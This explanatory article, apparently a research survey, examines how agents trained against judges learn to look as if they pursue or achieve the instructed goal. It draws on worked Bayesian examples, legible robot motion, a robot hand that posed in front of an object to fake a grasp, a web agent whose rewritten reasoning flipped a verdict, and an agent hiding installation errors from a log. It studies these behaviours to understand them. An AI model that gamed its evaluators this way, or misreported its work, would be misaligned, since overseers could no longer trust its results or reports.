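# Agents trained to look as if they pursue the instructed goal

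## How a judge infers a goal, and why the inference can be wrong about the task

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brought more reward. In a board game, a program can compute the reward from the result. For tasks like tidying a kitchen or booking a hotel, there may be no program that can tell whether the agent did the job, so developers have a judge, either a person or another model, watch the attempt and assign the reward. One such reward rises when the judge concludes that the agent was pursuing the goal in its instructions. The agent can raise this reward by doing the task, but also by making it look obvious that it is pursuing the goal, even if it never finishes the task.

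A household robot is told to "put the mug in the sink", which is its *instructed goal*. The mug is on a table among some plates. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks each movement based on what the camera shows. The record of one attempt is called a *trajectory*. It contains the images and movements in order and, if the agent is built on a language model, the reasoning it wrote along the way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, defines a trajectory of K steps as a list of triples (o, c, a), where o is the observation, such as a screenshot, c is the written reasoning and a is the action. A *trajectory judge* reads or watches this record and returns a score, which training uses as the reward.

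The score depends on how much of the record the judge sees. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge model rated how much each step helped as an agent heated a mug. Opening the microwave scored low at first. Its score rose to 0.66 when the judge could also see the mug being heated, and to 0.76 when it could see the full trajectory. The judge was not asked to name the agent's goal.

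### Three questions a judge may answer

A judge of the kitchen robot might answer any of these:

- Was the task done? A *success judge* wants to know whether the mug is in the sink.
- Does the behaviour fit the instruction? Here the route and the manner count as well as the result.
- Which goal was the agent pursuing? The answer concerns the robot and not the mug.

*Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to follow written directions through indoor scenes. The directions might tell an agent to turn towards the kitchen, pass a table, go down the hallway and stop in front of the toilet. On the benchmark, an agent succeeds if it ends within three metres of the target. It can therefore succeed by wandering there at random, or fail because it followed every direction but stopped slightly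 too early. Wang and colleagues wanted a reward that scores the faithful path higher than the random one.

The robot's goal is less direct evidence of the state of the kitchen than either of these, and a judge who identifies the goal correctly may still not know where the mug is. A robot can pursue the instructed goal and drop the mug on the way, while a robot trying to clear the whole table can put the mug in the sink as its first step.

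### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by running a model of planning backwards. In its simplest form the calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the judge gave the goal before watching. P(trajectory | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would behave in this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The judge multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal on a list, then normalizes the products by dividing each one by their sum, so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior.

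Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assumed an agent that plans well but noisily. The probability that it picks an action grows exponentially with the action's expected value, and a parameter β sets how strictly it keeps to the best one. In their first experiment, sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. As long as a dot followed roughly the shortest path to both A and B, people rated the two about equally. Once the dot had passed the obstacle, a step towards either goal was enough for people to decide between them. When the obstacle was a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to B, people who saw the dot go round the wall thought B much less likely.

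A trajectory fits several goals whenever agents with those goals would act alike in that setting. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cook sent to fetch two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified three causes of this ambiguity in the more general problem of recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour. First, a reward function that is the same everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Second, shifting and rescaling the rewards doesn't change the agent's choices, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, two quite different reward functions may call for the same actions in every situation the setting presents. Amin and Singh showed that an observer can reduce this last ambiguity, and in some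 cases remove it, by watching the agent in several well-chosen environments, which a judge who scores one attempt in one kitchen cannot do.

The same formula can take words as evidence. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that infers which of four coloured gems a human and a robot are cooperating to fetch. The model starts with all four gems equally likely, then uses the pair's actions and what the human tells the robot, such as a request for the blue key. Its inferences correlated at 0.96 with those of human participants, and inference settled on the right gem faster with the words than without them. The model assumes that people speak in order to get the gem. That assumption fails when an agent produces text because the text itself earns reward.

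### A failed attempt with the highest score

In an invented example, a robot's reward is the judge's posterior probability that the robot is pursuing the instructed goal. The judge considers two goals, the instructed one (put the mug in the sink) and a rival (clear the table), and gives each a prior of 0.5. The attempt ends when the mug reaches the sink or after one minute, so the judge never sees what the robot would have done next.

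In the *efficient success*, the robot takes the nearest object, the mug, straight to the sink. A robot with the instructed goal would often do this, and so would a table-clearing robot that starts with the nearest object. In the *exaggerated success*, the robot swings its arm wide around the plates, lifts the mug high and then puts it in the sink. Few robots would move this way, and a robot that meant to come back for the plates would almost never do so. In the *posing failure*, the robot grips the mug and holds it out towards the sink until the minute is over. A robot with the instructed goal might occasionally stall in exactly that position, but a table-clearing robot almost never would.

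| Attempt | Likelihood, instructed goal | Likelihood, rival goal | Ratio | Posterior of instructed goal | Mug in sink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient success | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Exaggerated success | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Posing failure | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.95 | No |

The equal priors cancel, so the judge's posterior for the instructed goal after the efficient success is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. The other posteriors are calculated the same way. A *goal-inference reward*, which rises with the probability the judge gives to the instructed goal, is therefore highest for the failure and lowest for the efficient success.

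This happens because the judge normalizes over the listed goals. A robot with the instructed goal is fifteen times as likely to produce the efficient success as the pose (0.30 against 0.02), but the division cancels that factor and, with two goals, leaves only the ratio in the fourth column. A judge who scored attempts by their likelihood under the instructed goal alone would put the efficient success first. Raising the prior on the instructed goal to 0.9 brings the posteriors closer together, at 0.931, 0.989 and 0.994, but doesn't change their order. Changing the list of goals can change the order, for instance by adding a "neither goal" option. So can a bonus for the real result, though someone would then have to check whether the mug is in the sink. A bonus of 0.05 lifts the exaggerated success to 0.96, just past the pose, but the efficient success stays last at 0.65.

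The judge in this example reasons correctly. If the likelihoods are right, a robot that holds a mug out towards the sink very probably has the instructed goal, but it has still failed the task. Training adds a second problem, because the likelihoods describe robots that move in order to reach goals. Once training has favoured the pose because it scores well, robots will hold it whatever they would go on to do with the mug, and the judge's likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.001 will no longer be accurate.

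Rewards of this form exist outside invented kitchens. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, set out to make an agent's goal easy to read and rewarded each action by

exp(βQₙ) / Σₘ exp(βQₘ)

where Qₙ is the total reward the agent can expect under goal n if it takes the action and then acts as well as possible, and the sum runs over all the listed goals. With two goals, n and m, this reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Qₙ − Qₘ))), so only the difference between the two values counts. An action that sets the instructed goal back a little and the rival goal back a lot can earn more than an action that helps both. In the maze that Faria and colleagues use as an illustration this does no harm, since the route that turns away from the rival goal early is also an optimal route to the right one. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, pointed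 out that things need not turn out so well. *Legibility* is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the behaviour, and a policy that maximizes it can be arbitrarily worse at the underlying task. In their traffic example a car speeds up to show that it will not yield at an intersection. If legibility is all that counts, it may not stop even when the car ahead of it slows down.

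### Displays and reward hacking

A *display* is any part of a trajectory that raises the judge's score without advancing the task. Displays take three forms:

- A *staged end state* is a final scene arranged to look right. The robot leaves the mug on the counter behind the sink, where from the camera's angle it seems to be inside.
- A *narrated intention* is text about what the agent means to do or believes it has done. In an example from *Gaming the Judge*, a web agent had to book from 30 March and clicked 31 March. The researchers rewrote its reasoning so that it reported the correct date as selected and confirmed, and the judge's verdict changed from failure to success.
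- A *telltale action* is a movement that gives the goal away. In work by Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, a robot arm reaching for the right-hand of two objects bends its path further to the right than it needs to, so that a viewer can rule out the other object sooner.

An agent can display its goal, achieve it, and do no harm. The arm still reaches its object, and a person working beside it benefits from knowing early which object it will take. The display becomes a problem when it is enough to earn the reward by itself.

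*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formally defines it as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy must have been a reasonable stand-in to begin with, since optimizing the true reward with its sign reversed would also lead to bad results, but hardly anyone would call that hacking.

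### What the judges in the main cases are asked

Much of the evidence on displays comes from judges who were never asked about goals.

| Case | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Robot motion designed to reveal its goal | People watching videos, and a formula that predicts what they will infer | Goal |
| Simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp | People watching video clips | Success |
| Agents with recognizable skills | A trained model that names the skill | Goal, in the form of a skill |
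| Agents following written directions | A model that reconstructs the directions from the path | Fit |
| Robots opening drawers and stacking cubes | Models that score camera images | Mostly success |
| Web agents with rewritten reasoning | Models that read the reasoning and see the screenshots | Success |
| Language model answering mathematics problems | Models that compare the answer with a reference | Success, in the form of correctness |

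For agents that follow written directions, Wang and colleagues describe their reward as a measure of how well the path matches the instruction, but they compute it as the probability of the instruction given the path, which has the form of a goal inference.

The drawer and cube experiments use several judges. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of the attempt. In the paper that introduced it, *Robometer* (2026), the model also predicts progress. A second model, RoboReward, grades attempts from 1 to 5, and a third, LIV, measures how closely the last image matches the wording of the instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reprints RoboReward's grading scale. Under that scale, the model should judge only the final state and give a 5 only if that state meets every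 requirement. It should give a 4 if the final state is "correct in region and intent" but misses one minor requirement, so even a success score can depend on a guess about intent.

In the mathematics case, the judge has little to interpret. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied models that compare an answer with a reference solution. Some of these models accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

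These cases bear on goal inference because a success judge usually has to infer success too. The judge of the mug sees images of the sink, and perhaps the robot's own account, and a camera angle or a confident sentence can mislead it as easily as a judge of goals. Training also has the same effect with either judge, making whatever raises the score more frequent. The difference is in how the error can be detected. A success judge that accepts a failed attempt is plainly wrong, and anyone with correctly labelled attempts can measure its *false-positive rate*, the share of failures it accepts. A judge of goals can give the posing robot 0.95, be right about the goal, and pass any test of its accuracy at naming goals.

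## Robot motion designed to reveal its goal

Telltale actions are the only kind of display that engineers build on purpose. When a robot and a person are clearing a table and two objects are left, the person can take one as soon as they know the robot is reaching for the other. Dragan and Srinivasa used this example in 2013 to introduce a method for planning motion that reveals its goal as early as possible. Their method judges each path with a formula that predicts which goal an onlooker will infer. The formula doesn't have to check for success, because every path the planner considers ends at the right object.

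### An observer who expects efficiency

The formula assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. It uses a function C that is lower for more efficient paths. In most of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, C was half the squared speed, added up over the motion, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed. *Predictability* is how closely the behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They scored it as exp(−C), so the straight reach is the most predictable.

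An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the other direction. Suppose the robot's hand started at S and is now at Q, and let V_G(Q) be the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G. The observer's probability for G is then

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

The numerator contains the cost of the motion so far and the minimum cost of finishing from Q, and the denominator contains the minimum cost of the whole trip. A goal looks likely if going there through Q adds little to that minimum. But the cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer normalizes. As with the posing robot in the kitchen, the formula only compares the listed goals with each other, however strange the behaviour.

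The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G_R, over the motion:

Legibility = ∫ P(G_R | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. With this weight, the first half of the motion counts three times as much as the second.

### Why the reach bends

If two objects stand side by side, the start of a straight reach for the right-hand one would serve almost as well for reaching the left-hand one. The planner starts with this straight path and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the legibility score, which bends the path out to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, noted that animators use exaggeration in the same way, although nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate.

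Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, point out that a path can raise the probability of the true goal by being either more expected under that goal or less expected under the others. The straight reach is already the most expected path to its object, so bending the path can only help by making it less expected under the other goals. The same score can also be aimed at a decoy, so that observers infer a goal the robot doesn't have.

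The cost above lets us calculate how much bending helps. With a fixed travel time, V_G is half the squared distance to the goal, so the odds of the right-hand object against the left-hand one are exp(d × s), where d is the distance between the objects and s is how far the hand has moved to the right. If the objects are two units apart, moving the hand half a unit to the right gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. After two units the odds are 55 to 1, or 0.98, and after three units they are about 400 to 1, with further movement always raising the probability slightly.

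Dragan and Srinivasa prove that legible motion can become arbitrarily unpredictable. With two goals and the cost used in the proof, legibility improves in the same direction at every point of the path, away from the other object. The improvement vanishes only at infinity, where the cost is also infinite, so for any path with a finite cost, a more legible path exists that has a higher cost.

This problem does not arise when the target is the middle one of three objects, because the straight path is then the most legible and any bend would point to one of the neighbours. In a scene with an obstacle, however, the optimization pushed the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect.

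### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa attributed this runaway bending to the formula. People who see a robot make an enormous detour may stop comparing its possible goals and decide that it is broken or doing something else. To keep the planner where the formula describes people reasonably well, Dragan and Srinivasa added the constraint C ≤ β, which they call a *trust region*. Once a path reaches the limit, the planner in effect maximizes Legibility − λC, which penalizes unpredictability much as some training methods penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point. The constraint doesn't correct the model of the observer, and only tests with people can show where the limit should be.

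In the main test, 320 people recruited online each watched a slow video of a dot heading for one of two goals. They stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the goal. Right answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The videos covered seven values of β: 0 (the straight path), 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Excluding incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check left 297 responses.

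All the paths with β of 20 or more scored significantly better than the straight one, and the average peaked at 40. It hadn't fallen significantly even at 320, though Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall after the peak. At 320, people tended either to name the goal almost at once or to wait until the end, so the score gave little information about how they interpreted the middle of the path.

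In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path with β at 0, 40 or 320, named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence and the share of correct answers were both higher at 40 than at 0 or 320. The overall effect on confidence was significant (p = 0.03). For the post-hoc comparison, the paper reports a significant difference with t(57) = 2.43 and p = 0.45, but these values are inconsistent. That t-value gives a p-value of about 0.018, or between 0.04 and 0.05 after the main study's correction for multiple comparisons. The intended value was probably 0.045, though the 2014 version has the same misprint. Even a p-value of 0.045 would be fairly weak evidence that too much exaggeration lowers confidence.

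There is much stronger evidence for their explanation. They also asked people how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal, and this belief was much stronger at 320 than at 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001). The formula could not have predicted this, because it didn't include "neither" as an option.

The cost C is another weak point. In the 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa report an experiment with 432 people that compared a straight path with a more legible one for the dot, for a two-armed robot called HERB and for a human. The legible paths scored higher on the combined score for speed and accuracy, at 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give about 2.5. But the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. For HERB, people didn't find the straight path more predictable than the legible one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how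 they would expect HERB to reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

### Adding "neither goal" to the list

The kitchen judge had only two goals to choose from and gave the posing failure the highest score. Suppose the judge adds a third hypothesis, that the robot is pursuing neither goal, and gives all three hypotheses the same prior. Suppose also that such a robot produces each of the three trajectories with likelihood 0.05. The posterior of the instructed goal after the efficient success is now 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.55.

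| Attempt | Instructed goal | Rival goal | Neither goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient success | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Exaggerated success | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Posing failure | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The ranking has reversed. The pose is rare under both of the original goals, and the judge now has another explanation for rare behaviour.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) defines legible motion as the motion that maximizes the posterior of the goal, P(goal | trajectory), and predictable motion as the motion that maximizes the likelihood, P(trajectory | goal). If the "neither" hypothesis has the same likelihood for every trajectory, raising that likelihood makes it dominate the denominator of the posterior. The ranking of trajectories by posterior then approaches their ranking by likelihood,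 so the judge gradually moves from rewarding legibility to rewarding predictability.

How much the ranking changes depends on the likelihood chosen for the extra hypothesis. At 0.02 instead of 0.05, the exaggerated success ranks first with 0.67, followed by the efficient success with 0.58 and the pose with 0.49. The order reverses completely only when the likelihood is above about 0.034. The extra hypothesis also penalizes odd behaviour rather than failure, so a robot that carries the mug along the usual route and drops it just short of the sink could still get a high score.

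Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, tested *explicability*, a formal concept related to goal-revealing motion. They added a fictitious goal representing random behaviour, and rewarded the agent for making the observer doubt that it was acting randomly. In a maze with three possible goals, the agent walked straight to a visible cell that was consistent with all three, making clear that it was going somewhere without trying to show where.

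### Legibility as a reward

A motion planner can fix the end of the path in advance, but where a reinforcement-learning agent ends up depends on its reward. Faria and colleagues applied legibility to reinforcement learning with the *Policy Legible MDP*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step. Their method starts with one ordinary MDP for each possible goal. Solving these MDPs gives the expected total reward Q for each goal, which is used to compute the legibility reward given earlier, exp(βQₙ) / Σₘ exp(βQₘ), where n is the agent's true goal.

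This β sets how strongly differences between the Q-values count and is unrelated to the trust region. The new reward replaces the original one, and standard methods can solve the resulting MDP.

In Faria and colleagues' model, the reward depends only on the current state and action, which keeps the calculation manageable. In Miura and Zilberstein's model, the agent must also track how the observer's belief changes. When Faria and colleagues compared the two in mazes, their own model always found a solution, while the belief-tracking one failed to find one within two hours in 40 to 60% of runs in most of the tests.

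They also tested their policies on 150 people. Each person watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew which area it was heading for. People who watched the legible policy were right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for those who watched a policy that only maximized the task reward. Their average time was 15.67 seconds, compared with 18.22, with each wrong answer counted as the full length of the video. Their average confidence was slightly higher, at 6.08 out of 7 against 5.78.

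### Does the agent still reach its goal?

Faria and colleagues found that their method produced a route from start to goal every time in the maze tests, but they don't prove that a policy trained on the legibility reward will always reach its goal. The reward is positive at every step, so an agent may have a reason to put off reaching the goal.

Whether an agent completes its task can depend on how the designer ends the episode. Suppose a hypothetical agent values each future reward 10% less for every step it has to wait. It can stand still where its goal is fairly obvious and earn 0.90 per step, or walk to the goal in three steps that earn 0.95 each. Standing still forever is worth 0.90 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the walk is worth only 0.95 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.57, so the agent does better by never arriving. If the agent can stay at the goal and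 earn 0.99 per step, walking there and staying is worth 9.79, so it goes.

Lepers and colleagues observed something close to this. They used a different legibility reward, which penalized the agent for the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty about the true goal. In their maze, the observer could see only one row of cells and the goals. The agent went to the visible cell that best indicated its goal, then returned to it several times before going on. Each return made the observer more certain. Once the observer is nearly certain, the penalty is close to zero and the agent has little reason to finish, so they added a second, small penalty for every move. The agent then reached its goal, though it still went back and forth on the way.

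A reward for predictability can fail in the same way. In another maze, Lepers and colleagues rewarded the agent when the observer correctly guessed its next action. Without a penalty for moving, the agent could stay in a hidden cell and choose "down" forever. The observer was wrong about the agent's location but kept guessing "down" correctly.

Another remedy is to add legibility to the task reward. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) summarize earlier experiments in which they did this with an agent that walked through tunnels and tried to step on cells of one colour. They scored each action by its usual value plus α times the logarithm of the probability that an observer would assign to the agent's true policy. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the legibility score from 0.30 to 0.48 and reduced the share of tunnels the agent completed without hitting an obstacle from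 0.99 to 0.95. Raising α to 5 added only another 0.03 to legibility and reduced that share to 0.87.

Miura and Zilberstein instead proposed a limit on how much task reward the agent may give up at each step. If every action reduces the reward by 1 and there is no discounting, a limit below 1 rules out any wasted move. A limit of 1 would allow the agent to stand still forever, if standing still is one of its actions.

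### What legibility does for people and teams

Exaggerated motion is often worth the lost efficiency. In *Generating Legible Motion*, people only watched videos, but in 2015 Dragan and colleagues had people work with a robot and act on their guesses about its goal. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), legible motion made the interaction more fluent and gave people a greater sense of collaboration. People also preferred it to both predictable motion and motion that merely avoided obstacles. Faria and colleagues describe another study, in which a robot served water to groups of three people who didn't know whom it would serve next. When the robot moved only for efficiency, people were sometimes confused and got in each other's way.

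Training an agent only to reveal its goal can also help get the task done, at least when a partner needs that information. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) simulated pairs of agents collecting food that neither could pick up alone. The leader knew which item came next, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. When the leader was trained on the legibility reward, the follower identified the item sooner, by about 8 to 17 steps per item on the larger grids. These teams finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes, and in about the same number on the other two.

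Legible motion helped less when two agents hunted prey that ran away. On the smallest grid, teams with a legible leader caught all seven prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams without one. On the two larger grids, the teams did not differ significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who takes time to signal its target gives the prey more opportunity to cluster.

Recent work keeps the 2013 score but changes how robots produce the motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the score to control how strongly a movement expresses its goal, and generates the movement with a diffusion model, which works by gradually removing noise. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier diffusion method for needing hand-tuned weights and for ignoring how ambiguous the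 scene is. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to robots that help a user carry out the user's goal. The motion then shows the robot's estimate of that goal, since the robot has none of its own.

Goyal and colleagues questioned whether the goal is always the right thing to reveal. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway only needs to know on which side it will pass, not where it is going. In a study with 45 people, they compared robots that signalled their destination with robots that signalled the passing side. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled the side, particularly when it kept updating that signal, and they rated it as more competent and less demanding. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect this.

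## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp, and the theory of judges who see part of the scene

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner considered only paths that ended at the right object, so its exaggeration could waste effort but couldn't fake a result. A simulated robot hand that OpenAI and DeepMind trained in 2017 had no such restriction. Its task was to grasp an object, and its reward came from people who compared video clips of its attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This staged end state misled people who were judging success, not inferring a goal.

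### How comparisons became a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network, the *reward predictor*, learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward r̂ to each moment of a clip and predicts

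P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σr̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ in clip 2)]

If clip 1's total is two points higher than clip 2's, the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that a person will prefer clip 1. Training adjusts r̂ to fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the predicted rewards, and people compare clips of its new behaviour. They see less than 1% of what the agent does, and the contractors in these experiments averaged three to five seconds per comparison.

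Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless evaluators by assuming that 10% of answers are random, but the mistake about the grasp was systematic. A single camera image doesn't show distance directly, so a hand between the camera and an object can look much like a hand holding the object. Anyone who watches from that angle is likely to make the same mistake, and the reward predictor will learn it as a preference.

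More feedback can fix some errors in a learned reward, but it would not have helped with the robot hand. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent that played the video game Pong and learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of trying to win. People had stopped giving feedback early in training, so the predictor had to estimate the reward in situations nobody had judged, and its estimates were too high. New comparisons could correct those estimates. With the hand, new comparisons from the same camera would only have made the predictor better at reproducing the evaluators' mistake.

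To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI says this addressed the problem, but doesn't report how often the hand faked a grasp, in how many training runs, how many evaluators it fooled or how much the lines helped. The main text of Christiano and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the case. In a simulator, contact between the fingers and the object could have provided a hidden measure of how many grasps were real.

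### How good an attempt looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for evaluators who see only part of what happens. In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a video or a log file. A sequence of states s has a true return G(s), which is the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator sees the observations O(s), considers which sequences could have produced them, and averages the true returns of those sequences:

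G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the evaluator gives s′ after seeing the observations, so G_obs is the return as it looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between attempts by the same exponential rule as above, applied to G_obs. If the learning algorithm assumes that people saw everything, it will recover G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average G_obs. Training then favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

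An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate an attempt. The *overestimation error*, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't.

The robot hand can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the hand covers the object in the image, the evaluator is 80% sure the hand is holding it. One policy tries to grasp the object and succeeds 70% of the time; the other 30%, the object visibly rolls away. Another policy always places the hand in front of the object without grasping it.

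| Policy | True return, J | Apparent return, J_obs | Average E⁺ | Average E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Posing | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Posing looks better because it never visibly fails, and it would still look better to a more sceptical evaluator. If the image made the evaluator only 10% sure of a grasp, posing would lead by 0.10 to 0.07.

Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which no rule for choosing between the observations leads to the best policy. For the hand, if evaluators prefer the image of an apparent grasp, posing earns the most reward because it produces that image every time. If they prefer the image of the object rolling away, dropping the object earns the most. An honest attempt produces a mixture of the two images, so it doesn't earn the most under either preference.

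### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is also higher. It looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its J is also lower. The evaluator underrates it less, but it achieves less.

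Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but not J, so it looks best without being best, and a policy π* maximizes J but not J_obs. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. An attempt can't be both overestimated and underestimated, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over all the attempts a policy makes gives

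average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, so π_obs has higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than π*. Higher overestimation is deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. Lower underestimation is overjustification, because J is also lower. The condition that π* doesn't maximize J_obs ensures that π_obs looks strictly better, as deceptive inflation requires.

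*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which J_obs − J must rise by at least as much as the true return falls. For the robot hand, the difference rises by 0.94, from −0.14 to 0.80, while the true return falls by 0.70.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will always choose a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy looks better than it is, and others in which an inferior policy looks worse than it is, so a misleading appearance doesn't prove that a policy is bad. They also show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the attempt and reasons perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that the hand always posed would give its apparent grasps no credit. In practice, the evaluator's beliefs can become outdated when the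 policy changes, as the kitchen judge's likelihoods did once training favoured the pose.

### Installing software while the evaluator reads the log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that runs computations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent gets 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further r points, where r reflects how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

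A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped after installing them, for a total of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure, for a total of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of h, it values the log at 1 − h(5 + r). It values a logged failure at −4, its true total. A hidden failure therefore gets a higher rating than a logged one whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the agent does better by logging its errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

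The table gives average returns for two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested, both with r = 1. In setting A, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 0.5. In setting B, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 0.9.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, A | Apparent return, A | True return, B | Apparent return, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
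| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In setting A, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but training favours a policy that hides them. The evaluator overestimates the policy that hides errors by 1.5 points on average, so this is a case of deceptive inflation.

In setting B, CUDA rarely works, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the suspicious evaluator would probably take the short log for a hidden failure, which makes stopping look like the worst option. Training therefore favours trying CUDA with the errors logged. This is overjustification, because the agent loses 3.5 points compared with stopping in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

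A more trusting evaluator would not solve the problem in setting B. Hiding errors produces either the same short log as stopping or a log that shows a successful installation. As long as CUDA has some chance of success, training therefore won't favour stopping at any value of h or r, even though stopping is the best policy whenever that chance is below one third.

### An honest display can waste effort

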